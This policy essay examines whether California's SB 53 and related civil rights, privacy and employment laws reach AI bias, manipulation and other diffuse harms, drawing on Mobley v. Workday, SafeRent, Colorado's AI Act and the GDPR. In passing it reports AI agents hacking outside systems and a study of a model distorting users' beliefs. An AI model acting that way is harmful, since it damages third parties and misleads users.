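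Other harms on the critics' lists have little to do with training. News sites lose readers because companies replace lists of links with complete answers. This product decision would have the same effect even if the model were unbiased. Fraud depends mostly on the fraudster, although a developer can train a model to refuse some requests.

Researchers could test this premise by swapping the model inside an otherwise unchanged hiring product, then keeping the model and varying the employer's instructions. If the bias changed with the instructions but not with the model, the developer would be the wrong party to regulate. The answer will probably differ by harm, so the gap argument may hold for bias but not for the decline of journalism.

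### A gap in one statute is not a gap in the law

The most common reply to the critics is that SB 53 is one law among many. McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, says that before lawmakers restrict a technology, they should ask what the specific harm is and whether existing law can handle it. He thinks it usually can. The New Republic makes the same point against the congressional letter, noting that California already has laws on deceptive AI in elections, non-consensual deepfakes and discrimination in employment.

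This reply shifts the burden of proof to the critics, who have to show that the other laws fail, not just that SB 53 omits these harms. It doesn't settle the matter, because a law against employment discrimination may bind the employer but not the developer. The third premise would be false if courts regularly held developers liable for biased models under existing law, or if regulators made them retrain such models.

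Even a law that applies to the right company may not help if nobody uses it. Smuha identifies three reasons why people often don't. Under the "knowledge gap problem", people can't see how a system works, or that it was used on them, so they don't notice the harm or can't prove what caused it. Under the "threshold problem", they notice the harm but have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Under the "egocentrism problem", they have consented to a practice that harms others because they benefit from it themselves. For example, a person who lets a company analyse her data may help it manipulate people who never consented.

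American law partly answers this with the class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions will become especially important as AI spreads, because software that makes decisions about many people can harm many people at once. A class action directly addresses the threshold problem, since a thousand small claims together may be worth a lawyer's time. It helps less when people don't know that software rejected them, and it can't address a purely societal harm, which gives no one an individual claim to combine with others.

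McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish cases where "scale is more", meaning that a larger activity does more of the same harm, from cases where "scale is different", meaning that size creates another type of harm. They warn that lawmakers who confuse the two may choose the wrong remedies and even regulate the wrong companies. Ten thousand discriminatory rejections seem to be more of a harm that the law already recognises. A chatbot that slightly shifts the opinions of a hundred million voters seems to create a different type of harm, because one person doing the same to a neighbour would be having an ordinary conversation.

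Even where the gap is real, other laws can fill it. A New York bill, S7263, would make developers liable when their chatbots give advice that normally comes from licensed professionals such as lawyers or doctors. Juan Londoño, who opposes the bill, reports in *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* (2026) that it left a Senate committee in March 2026. The bill shows that legislators can put a duty on developers without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Kolt's own advice is consistent with this approach, since he wants governments to use diverse strategies that are unlikely to fail together.

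### Would a duty reduce the harm?

Kolt argues for regulating developers mainly because they don't pay for diffuse harms. A company that spends heavily on preventing these harms bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers and competitors may get ahead. If this is right, developers will do too little to prevent such harms unless the law requires them to do more.

Adding "discrimination" to SB 53 might produce only a few more pages of disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the act would let a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The original RAISE Act's duty to adopt safeguards would have been a better model for the critics.

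Branch wants developers to test for disparate impact before deployment, regulators and affected users to be able to examine how a system makes decisions, and people to have a remedy when a system violates their civil rights. But the six issues in his testimony include state AI laws, civil rights, workers and financial risk, not the scope of catastrophe laws.

Defenders of narrow laws reply that it's hard to write a legal duty to prevent a harm nobody can measure. A developer can compare how its model ranks résumés that are identical except for the names. It's much less clear what test would show that a model has damaged democracy, or what score would count as a pass. Without a clear standard, a company can't know whether it has complied, and a regulator can punish whatever it dislikes.

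Critics can point out that catastrophic risks are hard to measure too. Nobody can calculate the probability that a given model will help cause an epidemic, yet SB 53 requires developers to assess that risk. Kolt warns that conventional risk analysis leads policymakers to dismiss dangers that are difficult to quantify. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide for developers, recommends tracking important risks even when no one can measure them yet. Alongside weapons and loss of control, it lists harm to democratic processes and "correlated bias", in which the same errors appear wherever a shared model is in use.

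But not knowing how likely an outcome is differs from not knowing what the outcome would be. Everyone would recognise an epidemic that killed thousands, even if they had disagreed about its probability beforehand, whereas people disagree about whether a shift in political opinion comes from manipulation, education or a normal election campaign. The objection is therefore weak against a duty on bias, moderately strong against one on manipulation, and strongest against a general duty to protect society.

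Better data could weaken it further. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed 1.5 million real conversations for signs that its model was distorting users' beliefs or values. A law could require such studies without first defining how much distortion is unacceptable, much as SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

Smuha proposes procedural duties of this kind, modeled on environmental law. They include mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to the courts for people who can't show that they suffered individual harm. None of these requires a regulator to quantify the damage to democracy, but that doesn't show that they would reduce it. The fourth premise would fail if developers under such duties published assessments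 for several years and their models did no better in independent tests than models from developers without those duties.

A broader frontier law could still miss some societal harms. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* argues that even the European Union's rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

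### Does catastrophe crowd out everything else?

Even before the state laws passed, critics complained that catastrophic risks drew attention away from more immediate harms. A 2023 essay in Scientific American argued that the real threat of AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In 2026, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* similarly argued that extravagant worst-case scenarios obscure more immediate risks.

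A coalition of civil society groups wrote the 2024 "shadow report" on AI policy in response to a bipartisan Senate roadmap. Access Now's *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people* points out that the roadmap mentioned "bias" only three times in 30 pages, twice in the appendix. People sometimes cite the shadow report to support the criticism of narrow laws, but Axios reports that the coalition blamed corporate lobbying and a preoccupation with spending on "innovation". This suggests that industrial policy, if anything, crowded out civil rights in the roadmap.

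The best recent evidence for crowding out comes from media coverage. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* compares two stories from 2026. When AI agents hacked outside systems over the summer, the press paid modest attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and predicted human extinction, the coverage was "orders of magnitude" larger, by the essay's estimate. It also cites Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, so there isn't much public attention to share. However, the comparison shows extinction crowding out cyberattacks, which catastrophe laws partly cover, and is little evidence about bias or privacy.

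Kolt, by contrast, says that well-documented harms such as biased algorithms have received significant resources, while larger threats to infrastructure and democratic institutions have received far fewer. He wrote this before SB 53, and the balance may have changed since.

Legislatures' actions are better evidence than newspaper coverage. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, the Brennan Center counted more than 149 existing laws at risk, from over 40 states. These laws show that years of public warnings about extinction hadn't stopped states from legislating on other harms. But because they predate SB 53, they aren't evidence of what happens after a state passes a catastrophe law.

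The three states with catastrophe laws don't look like states that forgot about rights:

- California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same year as SB 53, in addition to its laws on elections, deepfakes and employment.
- Illinois passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, two years before its catastrophe law. Branch cites a legal commentary that called Illinois and Colorado the only states then regulating such discrimination by private companies.
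- In New York the evidence is thinner, but the chatbot liability bill advanced in the same month that the amended RAISE Act became law.

Colorado passed a broad discrimination law but no catastrophe law. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, its legislators then spent two years delaying the discrimination law and trying to scale it back. Governor Jared Polis had worried from the start about the burden on business. A rights law can evidently run into trouble without a catastrophe law to compete with. The record so far gives the complaint little support, though three states are too few to rule out some crowding out, and the number of laws doesn't show how much time or money regulators have to enforce them.

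### Do companies back these laws because they are narrow?

Andrew Griffin argues in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that warnings of catastrophe are a marketing tactic. Companies use them to remind the public how powerful their products are, and can then ask for money and lighter regulation. On this view, a law that covers only remote disasters suits the industry because it does not regulate its everyday business.

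The best evidence for this is that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 but later endorsed the Illinois law. The New Republic adds that Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders of the working group whose report shaped SB 53, runs an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had also lobbied against SB 1047. This connection is a reason to look closely at the group's advice, but it doesn't prove that money influenced it.

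SB 1047 was also limited to catastrophes, yet Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The bill that OpenAI later endorsed differed mainly in its duties and penalties, rather than in the range of harms it covered. The Illinois law's duties were not the lightest available, since it added the annual audits that California had dropped.

SB 53's narrow scope didn't make it popular across the industry either. OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for all his documents about it. The New Republic also reports that leading figures at OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz set up a $100 million political fund to fight AI regulation. But some companies have supported rules on harms to people's rights, as Microsoft and Workday did with California's bill on automated hiring and credit decisions.

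Companies seem to care more about what a law makes them do than about which harms it lists. They might still oppose a frontier law that also covered bias or manipulation, even if its duties were as light as SB 53's, because it would affect their ordinary products and expose them to political disputes. Their endorsements so far can't show whether they would oppose such a law, since none of the frontier bills they responded to included those harms.

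## How does California divide the work among its laws?

California is the best place to test the argument that other laws deal with rights and societal harms, because if this division of labour works anywhere in the United States, it should work there. The state has SB 53 for catastrophes, and since 2025 it has also adopted rules on software that helps employers and other businesses make decisions about people.

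### Two technologies, two sets of risks

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the clearest official account of the division in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing on 27 May 2025. The committee distinguishes automated decision systems from frontier models. Automated decision systems score, rank or recommend in decisions about people, and the committee describes them as fairly simple tools that use past data to make predictions for one narrow purpose. Frontier models can do a wide range of tasks, and their abilities were growing quickly when the paper was written.

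The committee reasons that because the technologies differ, their risks do too. A system that learns from past decisions tends to repeat the prejudice in them. Amazon gave up on automating its hiring in 2015 because its system had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and was excluding women. Other systems don't work. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from a hiring tool even though she answered its question by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. The committee calls the risks of decision systems concrete and common, and those of frontier models speculative and remote for now but possibly catastrophic.

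Tests for fairness also differ from tests for catastrophic risk. The committee quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, who counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and says that a system is unlikely to satisfy two of them at once. An auditor therefore has to choose a definition for each type of system. Testing whether a model gives useful instructions for a nerve agent doesn't require that choice. This is a good reason to write different rules for the two kinds of test, and perhaps to give them to different agencies.

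But the committee also counts bias among the risks of frontier models, as it does in its later analysis of SB 53. It warns that if a few such models are widely used, their biases could cause failures across health care or finance. It even discusses political manipulation under the heading of catastrophic risks, next to biological weapons, though SB 53 didn't follow that classification.

The two technologies have also become harder to tell apart. Amazon trained its system on résumés for a single purpose, but an employer can now ask a general-purpose model to rank 400 applications. Experts told the California Civil Rights Council (2024) that employers commonly use algorithmic tools at every stage of hiring. A hiring tool that runs on a frontier model belongs to both of the committee's categories.

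Under California law, a model can be both a frontier model and an automated decision system. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The state defines an automated decision system by its function, as any process derived from machine learning, statistics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgment, and materially affects people. The rules on decision systems therefore still cover a frontier model that ranks applicants, but it is harder to determine which companies those rules bind.

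### The civil rights rules

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act protects workers and job applicants from discrimination based on traits including age, race, gender, religion and disability (Ward, 2025, *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*). The Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the act, published its first draft rules on AI in March 2022. The final rules took effect on 1 October 2025, and the state's Civil Rights Department enforces the act (California Civil Rights Council, 2025, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*).

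California's AI employment regulations apply to employers with five or more employees. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* explains that an employer can be liable for a system's disparate impact, even if it is unintended. Employers must keep the system's selection criteria, outputs and audit findings for four years. They don't have to test the system for bias, but testing can help their defence and not testing can count against them.

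An earlier draft, the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), went further up the supply chain. It would have applied the act's ban on assisting discrimination to the "design, development, advertisement, sale, provision, and/or use" of a decision system. Anyone who sold such a system to an employer would also have had to keep records of its training set, modelling and outputs for four years after the employer last used it.

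The Council dropped both provisions. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by lawyers at a firm that represents employers, lists these deletions among several changes that reduced software suppliers' liability. The Council also narrowed the definition of an employer's "agent". The draft had included any third party that provided services related to hiring decisions. The final version covers only those who exercise a function traditionally exercised by employers.

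That definition matters because an agent can itself be liable. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that workers can sue a business agent directly if it has at least five employees and carries out regulated activities for an employer. A vendor whose software rejects applicants on an employer's behalf may well be an agent, but one that only sells the software probably isn't. The company that supplies the vendor's model is even further removed from the employer's activities.

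Even the draft might not have reached frontier developers. The Council seems to have assumed that one company trains a system and sells it to an employer. A vendor that builds on another company's frontier model doesn't have the training set, so it couldn't have kept the records. The developer has the training set but doesn't sell a hiring system to the employer. The regulations' general ban on assistance predates the draft and appears to remain, but it covers only help with acts "known" to be unlawful discrimination, and a developer with thousands of customers could usually deny that knowledge. The most likely defendant would be a developer that kept promoting its model to recruiters after learning that it marked down older applicants.

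The Council broadened its rules on one point. Waddell and colleagues note that the final definition includes systems that generate content, so it covers generative AI as well as older predictive software. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by replacing a purpose-built scoring tool with a chatbot.

### The privacy agency's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates much of the same software under the name "automated decisionmaking technology". Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on this technology. The agency and the attorney general both enforce the regulations.

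Inside Privacy describes what a business owes people when it uses the technology for a "significant decision", such as hiring, pay or dismissal:

- a notice before it uses the technology;
- a way to opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human;
- an explanation of the purpose and logic of the technology, if they ask for it.

The business must also assess the risks before it starts. For uses that began before 2026 and continue, the business must finish the assessment by 31 December 2027 and send the agency some information about it, though not the assessment itself, by 1 April 2028.

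The notice could help rejected applicants who would otherwise never learn that software played a part. But the rules apply only where technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that "facilitates" a decision. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that companies would now claim humans were monitoring decisions when the monitoring was in name only.

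The final text offers some protection against this. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, weigh it against other information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it wouldn't qualify. But the employer initially judges whether its own reviewers qualify, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to question that judgment.

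StateScoop reports that Governor Newsom and industry groups had urged the California Privacy Protection Agency not to overregulate, and that the agency removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the rules. That change probably mattered less than removing the word "facilitate", since the agency told a worried commenter that the rules still apply when decision technology uses AI.

The civil rights rules cover software that only "facilitates" human decisions, so an employer remains liable for discrimination even if a trained recruiter properly reviews every ranking. With that review, the privacy rules don't require the employer to tell applicants about the software.

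### What the legislature added in 2026

In September 2025 the legislature sent Newsom SB 53, on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, on workers' rights. He signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. SB 7 would have regulated automated systems in almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It would also have covered independent contractors and, in most cases, required employers to give notice before using a system.

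AB 1018 was more ambitious. As the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in May 2025, the bill would have regulated both developers and deployers of decision systems in areas such as employment, health care and criminal justice. People would have had the right to be notified, opt out, correct their data and appeal, and independent auditors would have evaluated the systems. "Developer" here means whoever develops the decision system, so for a hiring product the duties would probably have fallen on the vendor first.

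AB 1018 seems not to have become law. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) lists four employment bills that the legislature passed in 2026, and it isn't one of them.

The most important of the four is SB 947, a narrower version of the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no such ban in any other state. A union federation sponsored the bill. The business group CalChamber led the opposition because it considered the definitions too broad or unclear, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

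SB 947 also applies when an employer relies "primarily" on a system, so an employer can't avoid the law just by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and, on request, describe the data about them that the system used. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to.

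The new law doesn't cover hiring, so job applicants don't get the human review or notice that employees get before and after a dismissal. It does forbid employers to use decision systems to infer an employee's protected status or to break civil rights law, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* (2026).

Newsom signed two other laws that day, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data on their brain activity. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek up to $500 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes* (2026). SB 951 requires employers to state in mass-layoff notices which jobs they are automating and with what technology, and the state's employment department will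 publish summaries.

Recent bills on disclosure likewise deal mainly with companies that use AI. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 1050, which requires a disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a synthetic performer, and AB 1609, which requires large businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a customer-service chatbot. A partial exception is a new law, mentioned in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before launch, since a developer that runs its own chatbot could be an operator. The law wouldn't help someone whose application went through a vendor's hiring product.

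### A hiring assistant that ranks older applicants lower

Suppose a California retailer receives 400 job applications in 2027, half of them from people over 50. It uses a hiring assistant that a vendor built on a frontier model. The older applicants are as well qualified as the younger ones, but the assistant tends to rank them lower. A recruiter reads the top 60 applications, and nobody reads the rest.

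The table shows what each company owes in connection with this ranking. Federal employment law also applies, but the table covers only California's rules.

| | Civil rights rules | Privacy agency's rules | SB 947 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Liable for an unjustified disparate impact; must keep records for four years | Notice, opt-out or human appeal, explanation and risk assessment, if no human was involved | Nothing, because it doesn't cover hiring | Nothing |
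| Vendor | Liable if it acts as the employer's agent, or knowingly assists discrimination | Perhaps a risk assessment of its own use of personal data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer | Nothing, unless it knowingly assists discrimination or acts as an agent | Nothing on the ranking; perhaps a risk assessment of personal data used in training | Nothing | Nothing on age bias; must publish the model's intended uses and general restrictions |

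An older applicant's best claim is against the retailer. She would have to show a "substantial disparity" in selection rates, a phrase that the civil rights rules don't define, according to Waddell and colleagues. The retailer could defend the ranking as job-related and necessary for its business, but that would be difficult if the applicants were equally qualified.

The privacy rules would probably help her find out about the assistant. The retailer might say that a human was involved because a recruiter read the best applications. But no human considered the other 340, so for those applicants the software's output was effectively the decision. If the recruiter had read all 400 and given the ranking some weight, the applicant might never have received a notice.

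The vendor looks like an agent under *Raines* if the retailer has handed its screening over to it. If the vendor only licenses the software and the retailer sets the criteria and the cutoff, the claim against the vendor is much weaker. The developer is unlikely to be an agent because it supplied only a general-purpose model. SB 53 imposes no duties on the developer concerning bias.

Defenders of the division could reply that the developer doesn't need a duty of its own. The employer is liable, so it will want a tested product, and the vendor will want a model that doesn't lose it customers. The civil rights rules add to this pressure by making tests useful in court. This theory is reasonable, but it would work best if vendors could easily switch to a less biased model. As the Assembly committee observed, a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, and switching won't remove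 a bias if their models share it.

The pressure also depends on someone noticing the bias, which may be hard for a single employer. Suppose the top 60 consist of 34 younger and 26 older applicants. The selection rates are then 17 percent and 13 percent, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. If fifty employers of the same size had the same gap, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A vendor could see this if it collected results from all its customers, and a developer could test the model with résumés that differ only in age. California puts the clearest liability on the employer, the company least able to detect the bias.

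## Do civil rights and privacy laws reach the company that trains the model?

Under both federal and California civil rights law, the employer is most clearly liable for a biased hiring tool. Lawsuits have begun to extend that liability to software vendors, but the main rulings do not extend it to the company whose model runs inside a vendor's product. Unlike most American privacy law, European privacy law applies directly to that company, because it regulates the use of personal data in training.

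### How a disparate impact claim works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, binds employment agencies, unions and employers with at least 15 employees. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act binds employers with at least 20. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lenders. The Fair Housing Act is worded more broadly and forbids anyone, not just landlords, to make a home "unavailable" because of race or another protected trait.

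Disparate impact claims go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down a power company's diploma and test requirements. Rejected applicants must first identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

Suppose a company's software screens 500 white and 200 Black applicants, and passes 150 of the white applicants and 42 of the Black applicants to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, so the Black rate is 70 percent of the white rate. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80 percent, as evidence of adverse impact. The company would have needed to pass six more Black applicants to reach that threshold.

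The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The California retailer's ranking of older applicants would also fall below four-fifths, at 76 percent, although chance could easily explain that gap. (The 1978 guidelines don't formally cover age.)

If the applicants show all this, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win under Title VII if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A less biased model might count, so employers have some reason to ask vendors for one. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

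President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of whether such a claim can reach a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

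Workday replied that it only sells software, but Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software does the work.

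Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows its tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who buy it don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in this case.

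She dismissed three of Mobley's other claims. She found that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because he had offered no facts to suggest that Workday intended to discriminate. The third claim was that Workday had aided discrimination in violation of California law, and she dismissed it because he hadn't identified an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it.

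At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Workday's software is biased, or even that it rejects people.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) reasons that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. The standard of proof was again low, and Workday could later use evidence to challenge the grouping. More than 15,000 people have joined.

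Workday then challenged the age claim itself. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, it argued that the age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two federal appeals courts that agree. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March changed little. The age claim was still pending in November.

A June 2026 ruling extended the case under California law. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable as an agent unless its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines*, the California Supreme Court decision on business agents. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities. She also held that the state's law can cover applicants who live outside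 California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The class could be very large, since employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, according to testimony the plaintiffs cite (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). They argue that Workday applies common screening logic across employers, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, and that a court can therefore decide for everyone at once whether the logic discriminates.

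Workday answered on 10 November that there is no common logic to judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case involves three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people in the age group, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the expert received didn't include ages.

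Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare how often Black and white applicants advance at employers with the feature on and at those with it off. Lin will hear both sides' arguments on 9 March 2027.

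### SafeRent and the housing law

A lawsuit over rental applications got further and changed a product. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher, sued the company in Massachusetts in 2022 after a landlord turned her down because of her score. She and the other plaintiffs argued that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent, but not the voucher, which guarantees the landlord much of the rent. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average, so this scoring hurt them more.

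In 2023 the court let claims under the Fair Housing Act proceed against SafeRent, although the company said that landlords made the decisions. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

A settlement doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows that a civil rights suit can make a vendor change its software for all its customers at once, which no suit against a single landlord could do. SafeRent had designed its own score, however, so the case didn't raise the question of who is responsible when a product is built on another company's model.

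### Could a claim reach the developer?

A distinction in Lin's 2024 order will probably protect most developers of general-purpose models. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, she wrote, the spreadsheet company isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. An email provider isn't an agent either when the employer uses it to send rejections. A developer that sells general access to a model can argue that it is in the same position as these companies, and that the vendor turned the model into a hiring tool.

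The comparison between a language model and a spreadsheet is imperfect, because a model asked to pick the best 60 résumés applies its own standard of "best", while a spreadsheet applies a rule the employer wrote. Lin also looked at the function an employer hands over rather than the technology that carries it out. If an employer pasted résumés into a chatbot, with no vendor in between, the chatbot would do the work that made Workday a possible agent.

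Even then, the developer has a good argument that it isn't its customers' agent. An agent ordinarily agrees to act for someone, and a developer with millions of customers hasn't agreed to screen applicants for any of them. The argument would be weaker if the developer marketed its model to recruiters, and weaker still if it sold its own hiring product.

Two other theories remain open in principle:

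- **Interference by an indirect employer.** Some courts hold a company liable if it interferes with a person's access to a job at another company. Lin didn't decide whether this applied to Workday. The cases require some "peculiar control" over the relationship between worker and employer, which a developer that has never heard of the job would rarely have.
- **Aiding discrimination under California law.** The plaintiff has to show that an employer discriminated, that the developer knew, and that it gave substantial help. A developer that received audits showing bias in a customer's product and did nothing would be the most plausible target.

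Plaintiffs might also sue under product liability law, but so far that theory has developed mainly in cases about chatbots and physical or psychological injury. Developers' location shouldn't protect them, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. The June ruling's reasoning about Workday's location would therefore apply to them too, if they were agents.

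The gap is narrower than the one in Lin's hypothetical. If a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges without the vendor or the employer knowing, the applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employer, and perhaps against the vendor, because that claim doesn't require knowledge. But they probably couldn't get an order requiring the developer to retrain the model.

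### Colorado tried to regulate developers and retreated

A statute could impose the duty that the courts haven't. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Alston & Bird describe these as systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. The act also required deployers to assess the impact of their systems, and developers to give deployers the information they needed to do so.

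The act never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. The attorney general then confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original act, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time.

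Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining requirements are mostly about transparency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law will require documentation and give people rights when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about them, starting on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The law is broader than the old act in one respect, because it has no exemption for small businesses that use the technology.

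Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that the replacement law still puts requirements on developers of automated decision technology. But in both laws "developer" means whoever builds the decision system, which for a hiring product would usually be the vendor. A company that trains a general-purpose model could reasonably have argued that even the 2024 act didn't apply to it, unless it offered the model for important decisions. Colorado therefore never really tested a duty on frontier developers, though it did show how hard it is to keep an anti-discrimination duty on companies further down the chain.

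### Privacy law in Europe reaches training

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on whoever controls the use of personal data. A developer that collects web pages containing people's names, opinions or medical histories and decides to train a model on them is a "controller". It needs a legal basis for the training, whatever its customers later do with the model.

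The usual legal basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh that interest. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on how to apply this test to AI models. The Board accepted that developers can rely on this basis, but only case by case, and listed factors such as whether people could reasonably expect the use and whether they could object to it.

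The Board also concluded that a trained model can contain personal data, even though its weights are numbers rather than stored documents. Hamburg's regulator had argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data at all. In the Board's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of users obtaining it through their queries are both insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR continues to apply to the model, and a company that runs it may have duties too.

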